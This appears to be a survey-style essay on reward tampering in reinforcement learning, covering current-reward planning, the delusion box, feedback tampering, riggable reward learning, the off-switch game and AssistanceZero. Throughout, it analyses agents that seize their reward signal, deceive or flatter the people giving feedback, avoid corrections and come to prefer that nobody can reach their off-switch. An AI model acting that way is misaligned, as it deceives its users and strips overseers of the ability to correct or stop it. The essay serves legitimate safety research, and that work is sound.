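Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that random actions can explore well. On the arm, the agent needed about 25 actions to reach a target. If the environment's dynamics also change, so do the distances between states, and the agent would have to keep relearning which states are close. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead uses separate models for different parts of the environment. It keeps the ordinary full-size buffer and compares versions of PlaNet and Dreamer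 built this way with the local-forgetting agents on the same arm task.

All these tests assume that the new reward is the right one. If a broken sensor at T1 began to report 40, an agent that passed the LoCA test would soon head there from every part of the environment, and its reward model and value function would fully agree. Fast adaptation can therefore hurt as well as help when $R$ may differ from $R^*$. A later section covers MCVL, a method that vetoes some training updates.

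## Whether the agent comes to aim at the reward signal itself

A capable robot might break its own reward sensor if it worked out that a jammed parcel counter would give it more reward than delivering parcels. Whether it plans to do this depends on how it scores a future in which its reward has changed.

Everitt and colleagues call such an act reward function tampering. Designers hope the reward function will match what they intend as long as certain conditions hold, for example that nobody rewrites its code. An agent tampers with the function when it causes one of these conditions to fail. Delivering crushed parcels is not tampering, because the function still works the way its designers built it. Tampering is possible in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent capable enough to find those moves could set its own score.

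### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Suppose the reward function has settings $\theta_t$ that can change over time, so that the agent receives $R(s_t;\theta_t)$ at time $t$. When it plans at time $k$, it can add up the rewards of an imagined future in two ways:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k).$$

The first sum predicts the rewards the agent will receive, and a plan can raise it by changing either the state or the settings. The second sum applies the present settings to every future state. The agent's later actions cannot change what the settings are now, so a plan can raise this sum only by changing the state. Planning with the second sum is current-reward planning, which the literature calls current-RF optimization. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, hypothetical agents that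 can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

They illustrate the difference with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid that has two switches on the floor. One switch sets the reward for each rock in the goal area to +1 or −1, and the other does the same for diamonds. The agent flips a switch by standing on it. Whenever the agent steps on the user's tile, the user resets both switches to the intended values (−1 for rocks, +1 for diamonds). The switches start at the wrong settings, so the agent initially earns +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds.

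Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, and the agent can push all three into the goal area. An agent that maximizes the first sum flips the diamond switch and collects everything, for a reward of 3 per step. An agent that maximizes the second sum gains nothing from the switch, because under its present settings a diamond is still worth −1 after the flip. It collects the two rocks, leaves the diamond outside, and expects 2 per step.

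How the agent treats the user depends on whether it foresees that its later self will plan with different settings. If the user corrects the switches, the later self will remove the rocks and bring in the diamond, which the present settings score at −1. An agent that foresees this avoids the user, and it leaves the switches alone because flipping one would also change what its later self pursues. Everitt and colleagues call this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present settings. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not its route crosses the user's tile, so it has no reason to avoid the tile. Once the user has corrected the switches, it plans again with the new settings and fetches the diamond.

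| Agent | In the goal area at the end | Reward signal per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future rewards | two rocks, one diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, foresees the change | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-reward, ignores the change, route passes the user | one diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its settings does worse here by the intended reward than the one that tampers, because the settings it protects are wrong. Protection would have been useful if the settings had been right and the danger had been an accident that scrambled the switches. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two forms depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it. Tolerating correction also has a drawback, because an agent that plans only for its present objective may push the diamond into a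 corner and be unable to fetch it after the correction.

The type of learning may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if no one chooses this deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, are TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns from the next action it estimates to be best, may be TI-ignoring.

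The claims about incentives rest on causal diagrams, in which an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. Both forms need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Both also need rewards that depend on the state and not on the settings themselves. The foresighted form also needs settings that carry no information about how the environment works, because an agent might otherwise tamper to see how the user reacts.

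### A reward model that has learned about the switches

All of this assumes query access. An agent without it has to score imagined grids with its reward model $\hat r$. Suppose such an agent wandered over the diamond switch during early exploration. Its records then contain a reward of −1 for a diamond with the switch in one position and +1 with the switch in the other. Regression fits these records best when $\hat r$ depends on the switch position, so $\hat r$ learns that dependence. When the agent plans with $\hat r$, flipping the switch and collecting everything scores 3, as it does for the agent that predicts future rewards.

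Everitt and colleagues warned about this in a 2019 version of their paper, and the 2021 version keeps the distinction in its pseudocode. The standard agent takes as input a model that predicts rewards, while the current-reward agent takes a model that predicts states, together with the reward function.

Freezing $\hat r$ does not prevent tampering. The agent's "reward function" could mean either the program that computes $R$ or the learned model $\hat r$. The agent gains nothing by altering $\hat r$, because it scores every plan with the current $\hat r$. It does gain by altering the program, because $\hat r$ correctly predicts that the altered program will give higher rewards. In the earlier examples, only observed rewards could correct a wrong $\hat r$, but here the agent learns to tamper from them. A less accurate reward model that ignored the switches would be safer.

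Designers could hide the switches from $\hat r$ if they knew of every switch. But in MuZero and similar agents, the internal state comes to represent whatever helps predict rewards. Designers could also stop the agent from learning from rewards it obtained by tampering, which is roughly the aim of MCVL, covered later.

Query access is not enough either if the planner also uses a learned value function. Suppose the rocks-and-diamonds agent can query its reward program with the present settings, but has trained $\hat v$ on the rewards it received, including some from after a flip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\hat v$ gives 30 to the state with both switches at +1 and everything in the goal area, and 20 to the state with only the rocks there. A planner of depth three compares staying in each of these states. The present settings score the first at 1 per step and the second at 2, so the totals are

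$$1 \times 2.71 + 0.729 \times 30 = 24.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times 2.71 + 0.729 \times 20 = 20.$$

The planner would tamper at every depth up to six. The pseudocode of Everitt and colleagues avoids the problem because it needs no $\hat v$. An agent that needs $\hat v$ could train it on stored experience after recomputing every reward with the current settings, but it would have to recompute the rewards whenever the user changed the settings.

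### The delusion box

An agent can gain reward without changing its reward function by changing the function's input. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this in 2011 with a thought experiment that Hibbard (2012) recounts in *Model-based Utility Functions*. With each action, the agent may send the environment a small program, called the delusion box, that rewrites the agent's next observation before the agent receives it. A reinforcement learning agent's observation includes its reward, so the box can set that reward to the maximum of 1.

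Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box being real, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r p + (1-p)$, where the second term generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that earns 0.8 by honest work, the threshold is about 83%, and exploring can bring $p$ as close to 1 as needed. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about agents that pursue a goal defined on their observations and agents that try to predict correctly. They argued, however, that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use the box, presumably because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, but they do not depend on how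 the agent forms its predictions, so a better world model offers no protection.

Current-reward planning doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its observations either. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees only four tiles and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can in effect tape a picture of a diamond to its camera. The current reward function gives the maximum reward to an imagined view full of these fake diamonds.

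Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world and not on its observations. The agent first infers a model from its history of actions and observations. It then computes the expected utility of the hidden states that the model considers likely:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h,z),$$

where $h$ is the history and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 if a parcel is intact, and is 99% sure that it has crushed the parcel. Its expected utility is 0.01. If it now holds a photograph of an intact parcel in front of its camera, the history includes the act of putting up the photograph, so a good model still gives the parcel a 1% chance of being intact.

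The designers must write this utility function before the agent learns its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions or images of the relevant people and objects, and having it match them to structures in the model once these exist. If nothing matches, the agent fails. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but gives no general proof. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one has simpler problems, like those of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

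Everitt and colleagues accept the approach provided that the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads some beliefs, the agent can seek out those beliefs. Retraining the world model can also change what its internal states mean. As with changes to the reward function, the agent may protect its old model or ignore the coming change.

MuZero's reward model also takes internal states as input, but MuZero is not Hibbard's kind of agent, because its $\hat r$ learns to predict $R$. If the internal state records that something is covering the camera, and reward has been high when the camera was covered, $\hat r$ will predict high reward for covering it.

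### Learning what to value from a signal the agent can corrupt

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should be uncertain about its utility function and learn it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule, the agent considers every possible future history $h$ and weights each utility function by how likely it would be after that history:

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h).$$

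Current-reward planning scores a future by what the agent values now, while Dewey's agent scores it by what it would have reason to value by then. According to the same post, Dewey's approach does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense (gaining reward by acting directly on the reward signal), even though it seems to encourage the agent to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. This is because a fixed rule inside the agent's calculation determines which experiences may change its utility function. Physically rewriting the agent's code does not count as evidence about what it should value.

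The agent can still choose what evidence it will see. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes this problem for an agent that learns a utility function from rewards. The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in state $s$, including states where the agent has corrupted its sensor. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, which implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the state truly deserves reward $r$. If the agent treats each observed reward as the true utility of the state, observing $r$ in state $s$ rules out every utility function except those with $u(s) = r$. The expected utility of every action then equals its expected reward, so this agent is as prone to wireheading as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

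In one chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent expects the most utility if it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1. The observed reward then rules out the first utility function, so the agent values the loss at +1.

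Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by allowing only actions after which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ in every state that may result. Losing with a fixed sensor breaks the rule, because the agent is certain to observe +1 but gives only a probability of 1/3 to the position deserving it. Under the permitted actions, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

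which contains no observed reward. Losing now scores $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, ten utility functions and four ways for the sensor to behave. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The results cover an agent that acts once and receives one reward. The designers must also supply beliefs about utility that agree with the predicted rewards whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving these beliefs from a few states where the sensor certainly works, which is feasible with ten utility functions but much harder with an open-ended set.

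### Reward as a goal or as an editor of goals

Demski took the delusion box and similar problems as a reason not to learn the reward function at all. In his exchange with Byrnes, he argued that a planner should have direct access to the function that scores its futures and that learning that function "is asking for trouble", though he granted that hard-coding it is too.

Byrnes replied that an agent with a learned value function does not automatically want its reward signal to be high. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he divides the agent into a planner, whose desires are the learned value function and reward model, and a "little demon", the training algorithm, which edits those desires. The algorithm compares the reward with what the planner expected and adjusts the desires to shrink the difference, using crude rules such as crediting whatever the planner was representing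 at the time. The planner then pursues whatever it has come to desire, which might be candy or friendship, and might include the reward signal.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward, other things equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak drive to be more likely, if any arises, and gives three considerations that bear on this. The first is timing. If training mainly credits what comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to get much credit. The second, "Finders Keepers", is that the first accurate predictor of a reward keeps the credit, because training stops once nothing is left to explain. The third is inductive bias. Training may favour simple features of sensory input over abstract knowledge, such as knowledge of one's own reward circuit. Byrnes says he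 is still confused about how this works, and the same bias could favour the reward signal in a robot that sees its reward as a number on a screen.

A small calculation shows how far "Finders Keepers" reaches. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward model is

$$\hat r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if a parcel has gone through the door, $x_2$ is 1 if the sensor's counter has gone up, and the true signal is 10 whenever the counter goes up. If the robot learned $w_1 = 10$ before its world model contained the counter, its predictions are already exact, so $w_2$ stays at 0. A plan to turn the counter by hand scores 0. If it had learned about both at once and at the same speed, both weights would be 5. Turning the counter by hand would then score 5, less than the 10 for a delivery but enough to win when deliveries are costly. That is a weak wireheading drive.

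The protection depends on the first predictor being exact. Suppose the counter misses one delivery in a hundred. The weights that best predict the signal are then $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 10$. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error will eventually reach them, but about 400 times more slowly than it first learned the size of the reward, because only the rare misses distinguish the two features. One accidental turn of the counter without a delivery would speed this up, since the robot would predict 0 and receive 10. Byrnes's argument therefore seems sound for an agent that has trained for a limited time and has never tampered, but weaker for one that keeps learning for years from a slightly unreliable signal.

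An agent whose desires have nothing to do with the signal may also be unsafe. Byrnes expects that, by default, it would try to sabotage whatever edits its desires, much like the current-reward planner that avoids the user, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if the agent keeps that aim. He suggests training the agent to endorse correction. He also suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing that concept's desirability at neutral, which would require much better tools for reading such models.

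Demski found Byrnes's picture reasonable, but also found it hard to see how designers could ever supply evidence that would rule out the hypothesis that the reward signal itself is what matters.

### An agent that tests what its reward depends on

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, starts from that difficulty. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received: the distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that it is the number the camera reads.

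The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the distal hypothesis is true, the paper doesn't change its reward, so the agent loses almost nothing by trying. If the proximal one is true, the agent can get full reward from then on. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent's total discounted reward is then 60 without the paper, and 100 with it if the proximal hypothesis is true. An agent that gives that hypothesis only a 1% chance therefore still expects to gain 0.4 from trying. When it tries, its reward rises to 1 because the camera does determine the reward.

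Cohen and colleagues set out the assumptions that take this from an example to a prediction about advanced agents:

- The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it can gain by learning.
- It has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis.
- Both hypotheses rate the test as cheap.
- With a rich enough set of actions, the agent can probably find some way to intervene.
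- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

From these assumptions they conclude that such an agent would probably take control of its reward and then use whatever resources it could to keep that control, with catastrophic results for people. They acknowledge that the assumptions are open to dispute. Byrnes's considerations all concern the third assumption. "Finders Keepers" biases the agent against the proximal hypothesis whenever it learned about parcels before counters.

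Most of the systems described so far do not meet the second assumption. MuZero and Dreamer each have one reward model, which gives a single answer, right or wrong, for a covered camera. They do not keep two competing hypotheses about the reward or calculate the value of a test between them. An agent with a bonus for disagreement comes closer to meeting the assumption. If its estimates conflict about states in which the camera is covered, as they may in any unfamiliar state, the bonus leads it to cover the camera, and it runs the test without having reasoned about it.

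### Whether Turner's argument reaches planners

The best-known case against treating reward as an agent's goal is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the computations that made it notice the rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens a thought such as "this will raise my reward" only if that thought contributed to the action. Training also can't reinforce tampering with the reward signal until the agent has done it. An agent that already cares about other things may see that tampering would change what it cares about and decline to try.

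Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in proportion to reward. No part of such an agent needs to represent reward. A planner searches for plans with high predicted reward because its programmers wrote it to do so, so Turner's main point does not apply to the search. The point does apply to how $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ form, because what they come to rate highly depends on which features training happened to credit. This is largely consistent with Byrnes's view.

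Dreamer falls in between, because it trains a policy on imagined rollouts. The policy can therefore practise tampering in imagination even if the robot has never touched the counter. If $\hat r$ generalizes so that it scores a hand-turned counter at 5 or 10, imagined rewards will reinforce turning it. The argument that an agent never learns to tamper because it never tries is therefore weaker for any agent that learns from its own model.

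### Evidence that would separate the views

In a model-based agent, researchers can examine the reward model directly. They can give $\hat r$ imagined states in which delivery and signal come apart, without letting the robot tamper with anything:

| Imagined state | $\hat r$ tracks deliveries | $\hat r$ tracks the signal | $\hat r$ has split the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered, counter goes up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
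| Parcel delivered, counter stuck | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| No parcel, counter turned by hand | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training data consist almost entirely of the first row, so a low error on them doesn't show how accurate $\hat r$ is in the other two. Its outputs in those rows also need careful interpretation, because $\hat r$ may be extrapolating arbitrarily there. Researchers would have to repeat the test with many kinds of tampering and several training runs. They would also have to apply it to $\hat v$, because a value function trained on observed returns can restore the incentive to tamper.

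Experiments could also vary the conditions the arguments depend on. If "Finders Keepers" matters, agents that learn about deliveries before they can represent the counter should tamper less than agents that learn about both together, and the difference should shrink as the counter becomes less reliable or training goes on longer. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the order of learning should matter little for an agent that reasons well about uncertainty, and such an agent should run tests that risk little reward, such as briefly covering the sensor when no delivery is at stake. An experiment that kept $\hat r$ fixed and increased only the amount of search would show how much of the tampering comes from planning.

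The toy model of Everitt and Hutter cannot settle these questions, because its agents knew from the start what each corrupted sensor would report. Everitt and colleagues left it to future work to check their designs in settings where tampering is possible. A simple agent that never tampers is not evidence against the argument of Cohen and colleagues, which assumes an agent at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its reward arises. An agent would be strong evidence against the argument if it demonstrably understood the camera and the paper, could run the test while giving up almost nothing, and still left the camera alone.

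## Agents that can influence the feedback they learn from

An agent that learns its reward from people while it acts can get a high score in two ways. It can bring about states that its reward model already rates highly, or it can influence what people tell it so that the model learns to give high ratings to states that are easy to bring about. Everitt and colleagues call the second way feedback tampering. The agent can do this without touching any code, for example by flattering a user, choosing which user to ask, or keeping a user from noticing a mistake.

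Everitt and colleagues mention a real agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that a non-expert would think it was holding the object. They class this as tampering with the input to the reward, but once a reward model learns from the deceived viewers, it is training on their mistake. The agent found this trick by trial and error, whereas a planner whose world model includes people could find one by simulating how they would respond.

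### An expert and a fool

In an example from the 2019 version of their paper, the agent can ask an expert or a fool what rocks and diamonds are worth. Suppose there is one diamond and one rock, and each is independently worth +1 or −1 with equal chance. The expert tells the truth about both, while the fool calls both good whatever they are worth. The agent can visit either the expert or the fool, but not both, and then bring either object, both or neither to the goal area.

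After visiting the expert, the agent will collect only objects worth +1. Each of the two objects has a 50% chance of being worth +1, so the agent expects to earn $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. After visiting the fool, an agent that takes feedback at face value will collect both objects and count their total value as 2. It therefore goes to the fool. The two objects are actually worth 0 on average, so the agent earns 1 less on average than it would have with the expert's advice.

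The fault lies in how the agent scores its plans. Let $D_{1:t}$ be all the feedback it has received by time $t$, and $\hat r(s; D)$ the reward model trained on feedback $D$. At time $k$, the agent that takes feedback at face value maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} \hat r(s_t; D_{1:t}).$$

A plan can raise this sum through the states or through the feedback.

An agent can have an incentive to influence its feedback even when it already knows what the user wants. In a numerical example by Everitt and colleagues, the expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts have an expected reward of 0.5. The agent could instead visit the fool, who in this version always says "rock", and then pick up a rock, which always succeeds. If the latest feedback determines the reward, this plan earns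 a reward of 1.

Planners such as PlaNet and ReQueST score imagined states with their current reward model, so they do not predict how that model will be retrained. A value function trained on past ratings can bring the problem back, as it did with the reward switches, because it learns to assign a value of 2 to visiting the fool and 1 to visiting the expert.

### Learning processes that the agent cannot steer

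In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define the conditions under which an agent cannot influence the feedback it learns from. In their running example, a child decides whether to value a career in banking or medicine by asking one parent. Success is easier in banking, so a child who comes to value banking can expect a reward of 10, while one who comes to value medicine can expect a reward of 1.

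Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $u$ a candidate reward function. A learning process $\rho$ gives each candidate a probability $\rho(u \mid h)$ after each history. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$\rho(u \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} \eta(u \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

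In words, facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent's history only tells it which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_u \rho(u \mid h)\, u\Big],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, at the start and from every later point.

What the child believes about its parents decides which definition applies:

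- If the parents certainly agree, but the child does not know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. There is a fact to discover, and either parent will reveal it.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent gives each answer half the time. It is still influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines what it comes to value.
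- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its reward function by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, one can choose a large enough set of environments and construct over it an uninfluenceable process that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. An agent therefore has the same expected score under either process.

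The constructed process may contain reward functions that nobody intended. In the example of the parents, $u_B$ rewards banking, $u_D$ rewards medicine, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. One solution assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}u_B - \tfrac{1}{2}u_D$ to the world where both parents say "banker" and $\tfrac{1}{2}u_B + \tfrac{1}{2}u_D$ to the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer, so the two reward functions average to $u_B$, as required.

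An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it want the other side to win. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win whether or not it presses the button. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the button and then loses on purpose.

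A modified version of the child's example shows a worse defect of riggable processes. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother yields $10 - 1 = 9$, and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father is better under either reward function taken alone, with a reward of 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. The child gives up a guaranteed point to change what it values. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes an unriggable process never makes such a choice, while any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

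### Planning as if feedback had stopped

The simplest remedy is to plan as though no more feedback will arrive. This is the form of current-reward planning that ignores later changes. At time $k$, the agent maximizes $\sum_{t>k} \hat r(s_t; D_{1:k})$.

In the example of the expert and the fool, such an agent starts with no feedback and values each object at 0 on average. Every plan scores 0, so it has no reason to visit either the expert or the fool. If its route happens to pass the fool, it will still believe what the fool says, because the remedy changes how the agent plans but not how it learns.

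Everitt and colleagues want a correctable agent to accept corrections, preserve people's ability to make them, and avoid changes that would be hard to undo if people later objected. An agent that ignores future feedback meets only the first aim. It would not repair a broken feedback channel, and it may still make a change that is hard to undo, such as pushing a diamond into a corner just before the user corrects it.

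### Inferring a fixed intended reward

Another design treats the intended reward $R^*$ as a fixed unknown and the feedback as evidence about it. The agent maximizes the expected sum of $R^*$ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R^* \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R^*)\,P(R^*).$$

The likelihood $P(D \mid R^*)$ is the probability of the feedback if $R^*$ were the intended reward. The fool calls both objects good under every $R^*$, so his answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and visiting him is worth 0. Visiting the expert is worth 1. An agent that knows this prefers the expert and will travel farther to reach him.

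Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those they make for current-reward planning, the only incentive such an agent may have to influence its feedback is to make it more informative about $R^*$. This incentive is still dangerous, since an agent could forcibly interrogate a user to learn what they want.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this kind of inference into a two-player game. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot learns from the person's actions, so the person can act to teach the robot as well as to complete the task.

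The main drawback is that designers must specify the likelihood themselves. An agent can learn from data how people's words relate to things it observes, but it never observes $R^*$, so no data in its model can show how their words relate to $R^*$. The usual likelihood assumes that people are approximately rational and take better actions with higher probability. The Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons is the two-option version of this likelihood.

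That assumption fails when someone gives feedback under pressure. Suppose that, under the likelihood model, a person approves a plan 88% of the time if it is worth 2 points more than the alternative, and 12% of the time if it is worth 2 points less. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the plan is better by about 7.4. Ten approvals multiply them by nearly 500 million, even if the person gave all ten because they felt pressured by the robot standing in the doorway.

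A wrong likelihood does not automatically make the agent seek out misleading feedback. If the agent treats the fool as truthful and its beliefs are coherent, it must also expect him to call each object bad half the time. A visit to him is then worth 1, the same as a visit to the expert, so the agent will go to whichever is nearer. A visit to the fool is again worth 2 if the agent's parts contradict each other, as when a learned world model correctly predicts that he always says "good" while a hand-written likelihood still treats his word as true. A designer who adds Bayesian inference to a learned planner could easily introduce this contradiction.

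### Feedback the agent would have received

A further design learns from feedback that the agent has not influenced because, in the relevant sense, it never happened. Designers choose a safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, such as one trained to modest competence in a simulation. To score a plan, the agent works through three steps:

1. It predicts the states and the feedback that the plan would produce.
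2. Using everything it would then know, it infers what feedback $\tilde D$ people would have given if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ from the start.
3. It trains a reward model on $\tilde D$ and uses that model to score the states from the first step.

In the grid of Everitt and colleagues, the safe policy stays on the left side, where only the expert lives. An agent following that policy would get no answer from the fool, so what he tells the real agent cannot raise a plan's score.

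Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, writing its own message gives it no information about that reward. They show that defining the reward this way makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

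They tested it on a small grid with money to the north of the agent, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half. The safe policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the truth.

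| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
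| The same answer, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent already knows what each parent will say. It asks anyway when the answer will raise its score, and avoids asking when the answer will lower it. Avoiding the question most resembles wilful ignorance in people.

This approach requires a causal model accurate enough to predict what people would have done in a history that did not occur, and making that prediction for every plan takes a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if it invents a harmful new technique and the user objects, it may ignore the objection because the safe policy would never have prompted it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want the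 guarantee must get much right in advance.

### Whether the agent keeps deferring

Uncertainty about the reward gives an agent a reason to let people stop it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 using a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1, and that a stopped plan is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of $9 - 3 = 6$. If the robot first asks a person who knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

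Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that the robot has a reason to ask only while it expects to learn something. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose that, after much observation, the robot estimates a 0.001 chance that its plan is bad. Acting is now worth 9.96 and asking 9.99, so the robot will not ask if asking carries a penalty of 0.1. If people wrongly stop good plans one time in twenty, asking is worth only about 9.5, and the robot will prefer that nobody can reach the switch.

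This may be harmless, and even desirable, if the robot has learned correctly, since a robot that knows $R^*$ should ignore a mistaken order. But a robot can be confident without being correct. Everitt and colleagues note that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner can become sure of the wrong reward function if its likelihood is wrong. It will then dismiss the user's protests as uninformative, even though this is when people most need the switch.

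Designers could also give the agent a broader set of hypotheses, including alternatives to its assumed likelihood, so that it takes longer to become sure. This helps with errors the designers thought to include. But it only postpones the problem, because the agent will eventually settle its beliefs about the likelihood too, using rules the designers wrote.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs instead. The agent uses Bayesian inference or counterfactual feedback to learn the reward, but it plans as if its current inference method will never change. It then has no reason to stop people from replacing that method, even when it is certain about the reward. If the inference goes wrong, the user can replace it with a rule that returns a fixed reward function. This seems the strongest of the replies because it does not depend on the agent staying uncertain. Its weakness is that the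 agent will not protect the user's ability to make the replacement.

### An assistant that plans without knowing the goal

For years, researchers solved cooperative games of this kind only in very small settings, because planning over every possible reward function takes so much computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies such games to building in Minecraft. A person has a structure in mind, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the design. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, too many to list with a probability for each.

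The algorithm extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the person's next actions and the rewards. The search can therefore simulate both the person and the assistant, and score simulated actions without being given the goal.

Planning under uncertainty of this kind gives the assistant a reason to wait and watch. Suppose a correct block is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the assistant is 60% sure where the next block goes. Placing it now has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Now suppose that watching the person's next move will leave the assistant either 95% or 5% sure. These must average to its current 60%, so the chance of ending up 95% sure is about 61%. If it is 95% sure, it places the block and expects 0.9. If it is 5% sure, it holds back and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.55, minus any loss from delay.

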